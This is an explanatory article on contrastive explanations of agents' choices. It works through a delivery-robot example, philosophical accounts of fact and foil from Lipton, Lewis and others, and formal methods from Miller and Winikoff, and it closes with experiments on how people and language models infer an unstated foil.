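# Contrastive explanations of an agent's choices: why this action rather than that one

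## Agents, policies and the question "why this rather than that?"

A contrastive explanation is an account of why one thing happened rather than another. The right explanation of an event depends on what the questioner compares it to, so a correct answer to one question may not help someone who has a different comparison in mind. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) uses the example of why leaves turn yellow in November. Shortening days and falling temperatures explain why they turn in November rather than in January. If the question is why they turn yellow rather than blue, the explanation is that the green chlorophyll breaks down and the yellow carotenoids remain.

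Philosophers and psychologists studied such questions long before anyone asked them about machines. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and listed contrast first among his major findings. He argues that people mostly ask why when something surprises them, and that they compare it with what they had expected. In a well-known example, the 37th move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators, who had presumably expected a more ordinary move. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recount that David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, reportedly had no idea why the program had chosen the move until he looked into its calculations.

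### Agents and policies

AlphaGo was built using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Much of the work on explaining agents' choices is about such systems, and it uses a small shared vocabulary.

At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its current situation: s ∈ S, where S is the set of all the states it can meet. It takes an action, one of the moves open to it there: a ∈ A(s). The environment then passes into a new state, often with an element of chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result: r = R(s, a). The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy: π(s) = a. (Some policies are random and attach a probability to each action instead.)

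An agent that cared only about the next reward would never put up with a cost now for a gain later, so training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, a point earned fifty steps from now counts as much as a point earned now.

The quantity that does most of the work in explanations is the action value, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

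Q(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then π]

E denotes the average over all random outcomes. The first action, a, can vary, but the agent follows its usual policy from then on, so Q measures the effect of departing from that policy once.

An agent can use these numbers to act well and still be unable to explain its choices to a person. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that crosses a grid while a monster hunts it. The agent has only coordinates and numerical rewards, with no concept of a monster or of being hunted. The reason for an action may also lie well before or after it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) contrasts this with a classifier, whose output depends only on its current input and the model's parameters.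 An agent may turn now because of a door it will reach much later or a key it picked up earlier.

### A robot at a junction

This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. A delivery robot carrying a parcel stands at a junction. It earns 20 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for each step. Rewards are not discounted, and the robot cannot turn back once it has left the junction.

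The robot has three actions. The bridge takes 4 steps, with a 10% chance that the robot is damaged midway and loses 20 points, though it still delivers the parcel. The tunnel takes 8 steps and is safe. If the robot waits, it loses 1 point and stays where it is.

| Action at the junction | What follows | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 4 steps, 10% chance of damage | 20 − 4 − 0.1 × 20 | 14 |
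| Wait | 1 point lost, then the bridge | −1 + 14 | 13 |
| Tunnel | 8 steps, no risk | 20 − 8 | 12 |

The robot takes the bridge, which has the highest action value. The user who is watching expected it to take the tunnel.

The 14 is an average: nine in ten trips over the bridge end with 16 points and one in ten ends with −4, so no single trip scores 14. The 13 for waiting depends on the policy, because it assumes that the robot, after waiting once, follows its policy and takes the bridge.

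The values are exact only because the robot's whole world fits in a paragraph. A real agent usually has estimates of Q that it learned from experience, often in the form of a neural network, and Gajcin and Dusparic caution that such estimates can be inexact. [That caution carries over to explanations: an answer built on them can be faithful to the agent and wrong about the world.]

### Fact and foil

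The philosopher Peter Lipton called the two sides of a contrastive question the fact and the foil, and Miller brought the terms into AI research. The fact is the action or policy that the agent followed. The foil is the alternative that did not happen, which the questioner compares with the fact. Here the fact is the bridge and the foil is the tunnel.

The foil comes from the person asking, since nothing in the table picks out the tunnel. Waiting has the higher value of the two rejected actions, and a second user might well have expected the robot to wait. Often the person does not state the foil and asks "why did you take the bridge?" with the tunnel in mind. The tunnel is then an implicit foil, which the listener has to infer, as psychologists have found people do in conversation.

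A foil can also be larger than a single alternative action (a foil action). A foil policy is a whole alternative way of acting over many steps. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use foil actions. When a simulated car changes lane, for example, the foil is another manoeuvre it could have made at that moment. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up, an alternative that no single action captures. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, use as the foil a complete policy that the user already knows, which might be what the user would have done without the agent.

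The appropriate size depends on the task. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that a passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to care why the car turned the steering wheel slightly, but quite likely to care why it took one route rather than another.

At the junction, a foil action and a foil policy can have very different values. Suppose the user asks "why didn't you wait?" If the foil is a single action, the robot loses one point by waiting and then takes the bridge, for a value of 13. But the foil could also be a policy of waiting whenever the robot is at the junction, so that the parcel never arrives and the total falls by one point per step forever. For the tunnel, the foil action and the policy of always taking it both have a value of 12, because the robot cannot turn back once inside.

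### Why this rather than that, what if, and plain why

Three similar-sounding questions about the robot need different answers. "Why the bridge rather than the tunnel?" is contrastive. "What if you took the tunnel?" is hypothetical. "Why the bridge?", taken literally, is a request for a complete explanation.

The hypothetical question is the easiest to confuse with the contrastive one, because both involve something that did not happen. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, says that a contrastive question is about something the agent did, with reference to an alternative, whereas a hypothetical question is about something it did not do. "Eight steps, no damage, 12 points" fully answers what would happen in the tunnel, but to understand why the agent chose the bridge, the user also needs to know what the bridge offered. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge this gap in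 their own method, which shows two clips side by side, one of what the agent did and one of what would have followed from another action. The clips do not explicitly answer the original "why", so the viewer has to infer the agent's preferences by comparing them.

The answer to a hypothetical question can also depend on when someone asks it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) distinguishes a what-if query, made without knowing the actual outcome, from a hindsight query, made after observing it. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge and is damaged through bad luck. In hindsight, the bridge scores −4 points against the tunnel's 12 and looks like a mistake. But when the robot chose, the comparison was 14 against 12. An answer to "why the bridge rather than the tunnel?" has to use that earlier comparison, since the hindsight one played no part in the choice.

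A complete explanation gives all the reasons for the fact without reference to a foil. Winikoff's example shows that it can be much longer than a contrastive one. His agents are of the belief-desire-intention type, with goals, plans and preferences that programmers write down explicitly. One such agent has the goal of getting coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card (its own or a colleague's), get decent free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, or buy good coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

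Asked simply why it fetched its own card, the agent returns six factors:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred using its own card to borrowing one
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives two reasons: it had its own card, and it preferred using it. The explanation omits Ann and the shop because they have no bearing on whose card to use. Winikoff uses the foil, here fetching the colleague's card, to filter the complete explanation. The example supports this approach, but it is one small case that he chose to illustrate the method.

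Likewise, fewer of the robot's reasons are relevant when the question names an alternative. A complete explanation of why the robot chose the bridge would have to mention the 20 points for delivery. Those points are irrelevant to why it chose the bridge rather than the tunnel, because it earns them on either route. They are ruled out by Lipton's difference condition, which requires an answer to cite a cause that has no counterpart in the case of the foil, here the tunnel.

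Researchers disagree about whether anyone really asks for a complete explanation. Most authors in the literature that Miller reviews hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue instead that a person can be curious about how a fact fits into the world without having any alternative in mind, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. That seems right for some questions. A new owner who asks "why the bridge?" on the robot's first day may have no idea that there is a tunnel. This makes the robot harder to design, because a user who expected the tunnel can ask the question in exactly the same words.

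### Two kinds of answer

An outcome-based contrast compares the consequences of the action the agent chose (the fact) with those the alternative (the foil) would have had. A state-based contrast identifies how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to choose the foil.

Outcome-based and state-based explanations are both in current use. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains a vehicle's choice of road A by comparing outcomes. Another route would have taken longer, so the explanation is that the vehicle chose road A to save time. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes state-based work that answers "why a rather than a′?" with a state close to the real one where the agent would have chosen a′. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes the aim in nearly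 the same terms, and adds that researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Authors use the word "counterfactual" in two senses. For Amitai and colleagues, it means the action the agent did not take, together with what would have followed from it. Gajcin and Dusparic start from the usual sense in work on classifiers, where a counterfactual is a changed input that produces a different decision, and extend it to changes in the agent's goals and preferences. In the junction example, Amitai and colleagues would send the robot through the tunnel from where it stands, while Gajcin and Dusparic would look for a different junction at which the robot chooses the tunnel.

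## What a contrastive answer has to contain

The difference condition, which kept the 20 points for delivery out of the robot's answer, came out of a debate about why people cite some causes of an event and pass over others. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, yet normally only the spark explains it. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that no property of the spark itself, such as being a change when the oxygen was there all along, can be the whole reason, because the same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. In an example he borrows, a peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to store food. The two may agree about the causes and still give different explanations, because the peasant compares this year with other years and the official compares India with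 other countries.

### How the comparison decides the answer

Alan Garfinkel made a similar point in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton in prison why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed at all instead of leading an honest life. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, which a fellow robber might have asked. His answer was true but didn't help the priest. Garfinkel treated the alternatives in the questioner's mind, which he called the contrast space, as part of the question, so the priest and the fellow robber would be asking different questions even if they used the same words.

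Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, made this the basis of a general theory. He defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and gave such questions three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

In a why-question, P is the fact to be explained, X is the contrast class, which contains that fact and its alternatives, and R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, uses the question "why did Adam eat the apple?" to show how much depends on X. The questioner may be asking why Adam ate the apple rather than another fruit, why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate the apple instead of throwing it away, but not why he chose it over another fruit.

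The weak point of van Fraassen's theory is the relevance relation, R. In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he had no adequate way to restrict it, so that with a suitable choice of R almost anything could pass as an explanation. Most accounts that matter for agents avoid this problem by requiring the answer to cite a cause.

In the 1980s, the Swedish philosopher Germund Hesslow described what needs explaining as a difference between an object a and a reference class R of other objects, with respect to a property E. To explain the difference, a factor must be a cause of the effect, and the objects in the reference class must lack it. Suppose a barn (a) burns down (E) after someone drops a cigarette in the hay. The fire needed the cigarette, the dryness of the hay and the oxygen in the air. If we compare the barn with itself on other days, when the hay was just as dry, the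 cigarette explains the fire. If we compare it with a neighbour's barn, where someone also dropped a cigarette but the damp hay only smouldered, the dryness explains it. Oxygen is a cause of the fire but explains neither difference, because it was present in every barn on every day.

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explanation is a kind of conversation. It therefore follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, which require a speaker to be truthful and relevant, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Hilton accordingly separated finding the causes of an event from choosing which of them to tell. For example, a firefighter who asks why a barn burned already knows that it contained oxygen, so mentioning the oxygen would break Grice's rules even though it was a cause of the fire. A list of every difference between fact and foil may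 likewise be too long to make a good answer.

### Lewis and Lipton on which cause to cite

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Any event's history is enormous, and a contrastive question narrows down which part the questioner wants. On his account, we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened.

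His example is his own visit to Monash University, in Australia, in 1979. He went to Monash rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. The invitation was a cause of this trip and would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His wish to go where he had good friends was also a cause, but it does not explain the choice, because he had good friends in Oxford too and the wish would have been among the causes of a trip there.

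Lipton changes one detail of the story and supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis too. "Monash invited me" is now a bad answer to "why Monash rather than Oxford?", but it still meets Lewis's requirement, because the invitation from Monash was a cause of his going there and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. The obvious repair is to consider kinds of cause instead of particular causes, so that an invitation from anyone counts as the same kind of cause. This rejects the bad answer, but it also rejects the good answer in the original story, where only Monash invited him. Since he only goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford in that story too.

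Lipton proposes that the answer must cite a difference between what actually happened on the two sides. It must give a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening. He models this on the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's account of the controlled experiment, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not and looks for what is present only in the first. An invitation from Monash corresponds to an invitation from Oxford, so the Monash invitation explains the trip if Oxford sent none, but not if Oxford sent one too.

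| Answer to "why Monash rather than Oxford?" | Would the cause have been absent from the causes of an Oxford trip? (Lewis) | Is there no corresponding event on the Oxford side? (Lipton) |
|---|---|---|
| "Monash invited me" (Oxford did not) | Yes, so it explains | Yes, so it explains |
| "Monash invited me" (Oxford did too) | Yes, so it explains | No, so it does not |
| "I have friends there" (and in Oxford) | No, so it does not | No, so it does not |

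Lipton's condition gives the better verdict in the middle row. But it depends heavily on the word "corresponding", which Lipton admits he cannot define in general. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence is irrelevant to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. In practice people know which absence matters, but a program would need a rule for identifying it.

He also describes cases that do not fit. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature went up. There was only one thermometer and one change of temperature, so there is no second history in which to look for a missing event. A particle that swerves because it passes through a field raises the same difficulty. So do agents' choices, since the robot at the junction took the bridge once and no second robot took the tunnel. He also leaves open what to say when fact and foil differ in several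 ways, some of which favour the fact and some the foil.

Despite these gaps, Lipton gives a persuasive reason why people name a foil. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different earlier if it had not happened, and that question usually has no definite answer. A runner who won a race could have lost it in countless ways. Asking why she won rather than a particular rival narrows these to the ways that rival would have won. It also holds fixed whatever the two runners had in common, including things the questioner knows nothing about. Lipton's practical example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine would not help the owner much, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing one of those could stop the engine. An explanation of why the car smokes rather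 than running normally is far more likely to lead to the fault.

### Does "rather than" add anything?

The philosopher Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why is it the case that P and not Q?" He held that if P and Q exclude each other, one can answer by explaining P in the ordinary way and then noting that Q could not have happened as well. If Temple is right, a contrastive explanation is an ordinary explanation with a trivial step added, and a designer who wants an agent to explain itself can ignore the foil, Q.

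One reply is that the same explanation would then have to work for every foil that the fact excludes, and it does not. Lipton imagines a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, if Johnson runs especially well in thin air and Christie does not. It does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams, if Williams is just as good in thin air. Johnson's win excludes a win by either rival, so exclusion cannot account for why the altitude explains one contrast and not the other.

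In his best-known reply, Lipton says that he went to see Tom Stoppard's *Jumpers* and that he prefers contemporary plays. This preference may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all, but it does explain why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. So something can explain "P rather than Q" without explaining P, which should be impossible if explaining "P rather than Q" includes explaining P. John Carroll, who defends a view like Temple's, answered that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept, because a preference only ranks one thing above another. Someone who hates contemporary plays but loathes older ones even more also prefers contemporary plays, and it would be bizarre to say that this preference explains their going to *Jumpers*.

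For Gijsbers, the difference is in what the person answering may assume. Someone who asks "why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" lets them assume that it was going to be one of the two plays, which the plain question "why *Jumpers*?" does not. In general, "why P rather than Q?" lets the answer start from "P or Q". Temple could add this assumption to his theory, but then the foil would contribute something after all. And once "P or Q" is given, an explanation of P also explains why Q did not happen, so there are no longer two separate things to explain.

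From this Gijsbers derives a rule for comparing the difficulty of two questions, one with fact P and foil Q, the other with fact P′ and foil Q′. The first is no harder than the second exactly when

P′ → P and Q → Q′

where the arrow means "implies". Take the robot. "Why the bridge rather than the tunnel?" is at least as easy to answer as "why the bridge rather than anything else?", because taking the tunnel implies doing something else. An explanation that rules out every alternative rules out the tunnel too, but not the other way round.

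Lipton also held that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. He thought that his being in the mood for a philosophical play could explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, but not why he chose it over *Candide*, because both are philosophical. Gijsbers objects that if another philosophical play was on that night, the mood does not explain the visit to *Jumpers* either. This objection seems right, but it leaves Lipton's case against Temple intact, since that case needs only one example where the contrast is easier to explain.

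### Comparisons between two things that happened

The words "rather than" can also join two compatible events. Philosophers often ask why Smith, rather than Jones, developed paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Both men could have developed it. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, that difference explains the contrast under Lipton's condition. Lewis's requirement is too weak here, because Smith's syphilis would not have been a cause of Jones's paresis and so meets the requirement even if Jones also had syphilis.

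Van Bouwel and Weber sort why-questions into four forms. The robot example illustrates each one.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the robot take the bridge? |
| Contrast between properties | Why did the robot take the bridge rather than the tunnel? |
| Contrast between objects | Why did this robot take the bridge, while that one took the tunnel? |
| Contrast between times | Why did the robot take the bridge today and the tunnel yesterday? |

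Only the contrast between properties has a foil that did not happen. In contrasts between objects or between times, both sides happened, so anyone with records of both can compare them directly. If the bridge was icy yesterday and dry today, the state of the bridge is a good place to start. Gijsbers calls a contrast between two real cases a contrast of parallels and treats it as two explanations that use the same generalisation. Smith developed paresis because he had untreated syphilis, and Jones did not develop it because he did not have untreated syphilis. A question about the bridge and the tunnel needs only one explanation, because the robot made a single choice.

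The distinction also appears in *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which adapts Lipton's condition to description logics, the formal languages behind many medical and web databases. In its example, a company that hires only AI experts hires Alice and not Bob. Both are qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in pure mathematics. Bob can ask why the company hired Alice and not him, which compares two people on the same property. He can also ask why the database classes him as a theorist rather than an AI expert, where the contrast is between two properties he could have.

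Their example also shows a flaw in giving two separate explanations. One existing method can explain why Alice was hired, and another can find what would have to be true for Bob to be hired. But Bob would have qualified either by publishing in machine learning or by working in AI, and only the first corresponds to the reason for hiring Alice. If the second method returns working in AI, the two explanations are both correct but have no common feature to compare. Mahmood and colleagues therefore use the reasons that applied to Alice to look for what Bob lacks.

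Gijsbers argues, against Van Bouwel and Weber, that the plain question "why P?" also has a foil, because it can always mean "why P rather than not P?". This works logically and lets a single theory cover every why-question, but it helps an agent very little. For a robot that took the bridge, "not the bridge" could mean taking the tunnel, waiting, having a flat battery or never reaching the junction. According to Lipton, people name a foil to avoid exactly this vagueness.

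### Miller's definition in a causal model

In separate work, Miller wrote down conditions that a computer could check, which neither Lewis nor Lipton had done. He used the structural causal models that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. Such a model, M, consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and those values make up the context, u. The equations fix the values of the rest. To see what would follow from a change, one replaces the equations for a set of variables W with fixed values w, which gives an altered model, M with W ← w, and then recalculates the other variables.

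Halpern and Pearl also define an actual cause. Roughly, X = x is a cause of an event if both occurred and the event would not have occurred had X taken a different value, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. A cause may have several parts, and each part is a partial cause. For instance, the label on a picture of a bee may depend on several of the picture's features together.

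Miller distinguishes the "rather than" question, in which the foil is a hypothetical alternative, from the question that compares two actual cases. In the "rather than" question, he calls the fact φ and the foil ψ. The answer is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X = x gives the values that some variables had and X = y gives the values they would have needed for the foil to occur. The pair has to meet five conditions.

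- CAC1: X = x is a partial cause of φ in (M, u). The values cited helped to bring about the fact.
- CAC2: (M, u) ⊨ ¬ψ. The foil did not happen.
- CAC3: for some non-empty set of variables W and values w, X = y is a partial cause of ψ in the altered model with W ← w. There is some change to the situation under which the foil would have happened, and the other values would have helped to bring it about.
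- CAC4: (X = x) ∩ (X = y) = ∅. No variable has the same value on both sides. This is Lipton's difference condition.
- CAC5: X is maximal. No larger set of variables would also meet the other conditions, so the answer includes every difference.

Miller's example is a program that labels pictures of arthropods from a short table of their features. A bee in the table has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, no stinger and two wings. Suppose the program labels a picture "bee" and a user asks why it chose Bee rather than Fly. The answer is the pair

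⟨stinger = yes, wings = 4; stinger = no, wings = 2⟩

The six legs are a partial cause of the label Bee, so they meet CAC1. CAC4 excludes them, because a fly also has six legs. CAC5 keeps both the stinger and the wings in the answer. This is sensible here, because a creature with no stinger and four wings matches nothing in the table, and the program would not have called it a fly. If the foil were a spider, the answer would include the legs, because a spider has eight.

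CAC3 handles the thermometer. It also handles the robot, where there is no second case to inspect, because the altered model supplies one. CAC3 defines the "corresponding" counterpart of a variable's value as another value of the same variable. That is precise enough for a program, but it does not always agree with Lipton's account. Suppose the philosopher whom both universities invited would have gone to Oxford if Monash had not invited him. If "did Monash invite him?" is a variable, "yes" is a partial cause of his going to Monash, and in the altered model "no" is a partial cause of his going to Oxford. This pair meets CAC1 to CAC4, so the answer includes Monash's invitation, which Lipton ruled out. Lipton would compare it with Oxford's invitation, which is a different variable. The verdict therefore depends on how the modeller chose the variables, and someone who wants Lipton's result has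 to build the correspondence between the two invitations into the model.

Some contrastive questions compare two events that both occurred, such as why the program labelled one picture Bee and another Fly. Under Miller's definition, the answer pairs a partial cause of one event with a different partial cause of the other. Each event occurred in its own situation, so the definition needs no hypothetical change.

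The definition gives no answer when the foil is impossible under every setting of the model's variables. If a user asks why the robot took the bridge rather than flying across, and the robot cannot fly, then no setting leads to flight and CAC3 fails for every candidate. The helpful response is to correct the user's assumption by saying that the robot cannot fly. If the user asks instead about a tunnel that was closed, and the model has a variable for whether the tunnel is open, then the closure can be the answer, because the robot could have taken the tunnel had it been open.

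### A filter for agents with explicit goals

Miller's conditions require a causal model of the agent, and for many agents nobody has written one. Winikoff's belief-desire-intention agents have a goal-plan tree, which is easier to search. The tree has actions at the ends of its branches and goals above them. Some goals require the agent to pursue all the branches below, while others require it to choose one. The branches it chooses between can have conditions, such as having money for the branch that leads to the coffee shop.

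A complete explanation of an action includes three types of factor from the tree. Desires are the goals above the action. Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. Valuings are the preferences that decided between the available options. Winikoff leaves out desires at the points of choice because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee".

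When the question names a foil, he finds the lowest node in the tree that has both the fact and the foil below it, which is where the agent's paths to the two split. The filter then works as follows.

- It drops any desire for a goal that lies above both the fact and the foil, since the agent would have had that goal either way.
- It drops the conditions on goals that the fact and the foil share. The precondition of the action itself stays.
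- It drops the preconditions of earlier actions. The justification is Hilton's old source, Grice: by asking about this action, the user suggests that it was the first unexpected one, and that nothing before it needs explaining.
- It keeps failed conditions and valuings only from the point where the two ways part, or from choices below that point on the way to the fact.

In the coffee example, getting its own card and getting a colleague's card are alternative ways for the agent to achieve the goal of getting a staff card. Either card would be for getting kitchen coffee, so the answer leaves out the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a staff card was available. It also leaves out Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, because they belong to the higher-level choice between the kitchen, the office and the shop. Only the two factors about the agent's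 own card remain out of the original six.

The same rules give a very different result if the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of going to the shop. The fact and the foil now diverge at the top, where the agent chose its source of coffee. They no longer share the desire for kitchen coffee or the conditions of the kitchen branch, and the choice at the top matters again, so all six factors remain. One of them is that Ann was not in her office. Lipton's condition would exclude this factor because it has no bearing on the choice between kitchen and shop. At a free choice between several branches, Winikoff's filter keeps the failed conditions of all the rejected branches, even those unrelated to the foil. The filter is simple to compute, but in places it is coarser than the philosophical condition behind it.

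Winikoff tested how much the filter shortens explanations on 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five branches per goal. He took these proportions from an existing 22-node tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, he counted the factors in the complete explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each foil the agent could have chosen instead as the first step on another branch. When the complete explanation had more than 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant as the complete one grew. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

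The contrastive explanations were shorter, as expected, because the filter can only remove factors. The more useful result is that their typical length levels off, since an agent with a large tree could otherwise give its user too many reasons. The test counts factors but does not check whether the right ones remain. It also gives equal weight to every foil that the rules allow, whereas a real user has a particular foil in mind, and the coffee example shows how much the reduction depends on the foil. User studies are needed to find out whether the shorter answers help people, and Winikoff also ran one.

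### The difference condition at the junction

The delivery robot has only action values and no goal-plan tree, but we can still apply the difference condition by hand. Suppose the user asks why the robot took the bridge rather than the tunnel. The penalty for each step and the reward for delivery are the same on both routes, so neither explains the choice. On Lewis's account, "the bridge was open" would count as an answer, since an open bridge would not have caused the robot to enter the tunnel. It fails Lipton's condition because the tunnel was open too, just as the invitation from Monash fails when Oxford has also sent one. The remaining cause is the length of the trip, which is 4 steps by the bridge and 8 by the tunnel.

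Gijsbers argues that a good answer needs a contrast of its own, in the form "P rather than Q, because C rather than D". If a robot says only "because the bridge takes 4 steps", the user still has to find out how long the tunnel is, which adding "rather than 8" would tell them. The same idea explains why a true but irrelevant detail can spoil an answer. Gijsbers discusses the claim that a sample of salt dissolved because it was salt under a dissolving spell. All salt dissolves, but mentioning the spell suggests that ordinary salt would not have. Similarly, a robot that reports taking the bridge "because it was a dry four-step bridge" suggests that it would have chosen differently in the rain. If rain makes no difference to its values, the answer misleads the user even though every detail in it is true.

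The chance of damage is harder to classify. It is a real difference between the routes, but it counted against the bridge, so it cannot be a cause of choosing the bridge, and the difference condition, read strictly, excludes it. Yet a user who expected the tunnel probably did so because the tunnel is safe, and an answer that mentions only the number of steps could suggest that the robot ignored the danger. Lipton left open this problem of differences that favor opposite choices. A better answer would include both differences: the bridge saves 4 points in steps, which outweighs the 2 points that the robot expects to lose on average through damage.

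These reasons no longer apply if the foil changes. If the foil is waiting once, the only difference is the point lost by waiting. If the foil is the policy of waiting forever, the main reason for taking the bridge is the 20 points for delivery, which were irrelevant when the foil was the tunnel.

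## How the foil is found when the question leaves it out

When a user asks only "why did you take the bridge?", whoever answers must first choose a foil. People do this routinely in conversation, and a recent pair of experiments gives some idea of how. Designers of agents have proposed several rules for choosing a foil automatically, but most are cruder than what people seem to do.

### How people infer the foil

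Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested three ideas about what makes a listener pick one foil over another.

- Prior expectation: the foil may be whatever seemed most likely before the event.
- Closeness: the foil may be the alternative most similar to what happened. Earlier research had found that people judge an imagined event more plausible when the imagined world resembles the real one.
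- Hindsight expectation: the foil may be what seems most likely to have happened instead, once the listener knows the outcome. This can differ from prior expectation, because the event itself is evidence about the situation.

They wrote five short scenarios in three versions each, which made 15 vignettes. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. The versions differ in whether she or only Frank wants cooler air, whether the window or the air conditioning cools better, and whether it is hotter inside or outside. The participants then read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant:

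- why Sally opened it instead of Frank
- why she opened it instead of leaving it shut
- why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning

The 200 online participants were all based in the United States. Each belonged to one of four groups and judged all 15 vignettes. Only one group, of 51 people, saw the why-question and chose a foil. The other three groups saw the same alternatives as plain events ("Frank opens the window") and answered a different question about them. Besch and Gerstenberg then calculated the percentage of each group that chose each alternative, 45 percentages per group, and compared the groups.

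| Judgement | Question to the group | Correlation with foil choice | Variation in foil choice it accounts for alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next? | .58 | 33% |
| Closeness | What is closest to what happened? | .62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead? | .82 | 67% |

A model that combined all three judgements accounted for 72% of the variation, only slightly more than hindsight expectation alone. In that model, closeness had almost no effect and the effect of prior expectation became negative. Prior and hindsight expectation correlated at .86, so the model had little information for separating their effects, and in such cases (known as collinearity) the sign of the weaker effect can flip. The negative effect therefore does not show that people avoided foils they had expected. Besch and Gerstenberg make the same point, and note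 that prior expectation had a positive effect on its own.

In a second analysis, they predicted individual choices rather than percentages. Hindsight expectation did much better than closeness. Both did better than treating the three alternatives as equally likely, while prior expectation did worse.

Hindsight can change the foil, as in the window scenario. Suppose Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader may well expect Sally to leave the window alone. Once she opens it, the reader can infer that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour. That explains why she did something but not why she chose the less effective way, so the air conditioning becomes the natural foil.

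The size of hindsight's lead is less certain than its existence. The hindsight group's question contained the word "instead", and so did every option the foil group chose from, which may have made the two groups' answers more alike. The foil group was also told to assume that the questioner knew everything the group knew, but someone who questions a robot often knows less than the robot does and may be asking for that reason.

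Participants also chose from only three alternatives, which Besch and Gerstenberg had written in advance. In real life the listener has to think of the alternatives as well as choose between them. According to other research that Besch and Gerstenberg cite, people tend to think of good and fairly similar options first, so some foils might never occur to a listener. Written questions also lack the spoken stress that often shows which foil is meant. For example, the stress in "Why did *Sally* open the window?" makes it clear that the speaker is asking why Sally opened it rather than Frank.

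### How language models did on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes and questions to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered each question 50 times with a single letter. For each vignette, the researchers checked whether the model and people most often chose the same foil. Llama-3.1-70B matched people on 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2 on 10, Mistral-7B on 6 and Qwen2.5-7B on 5. Random guessing among three options would match about 5.

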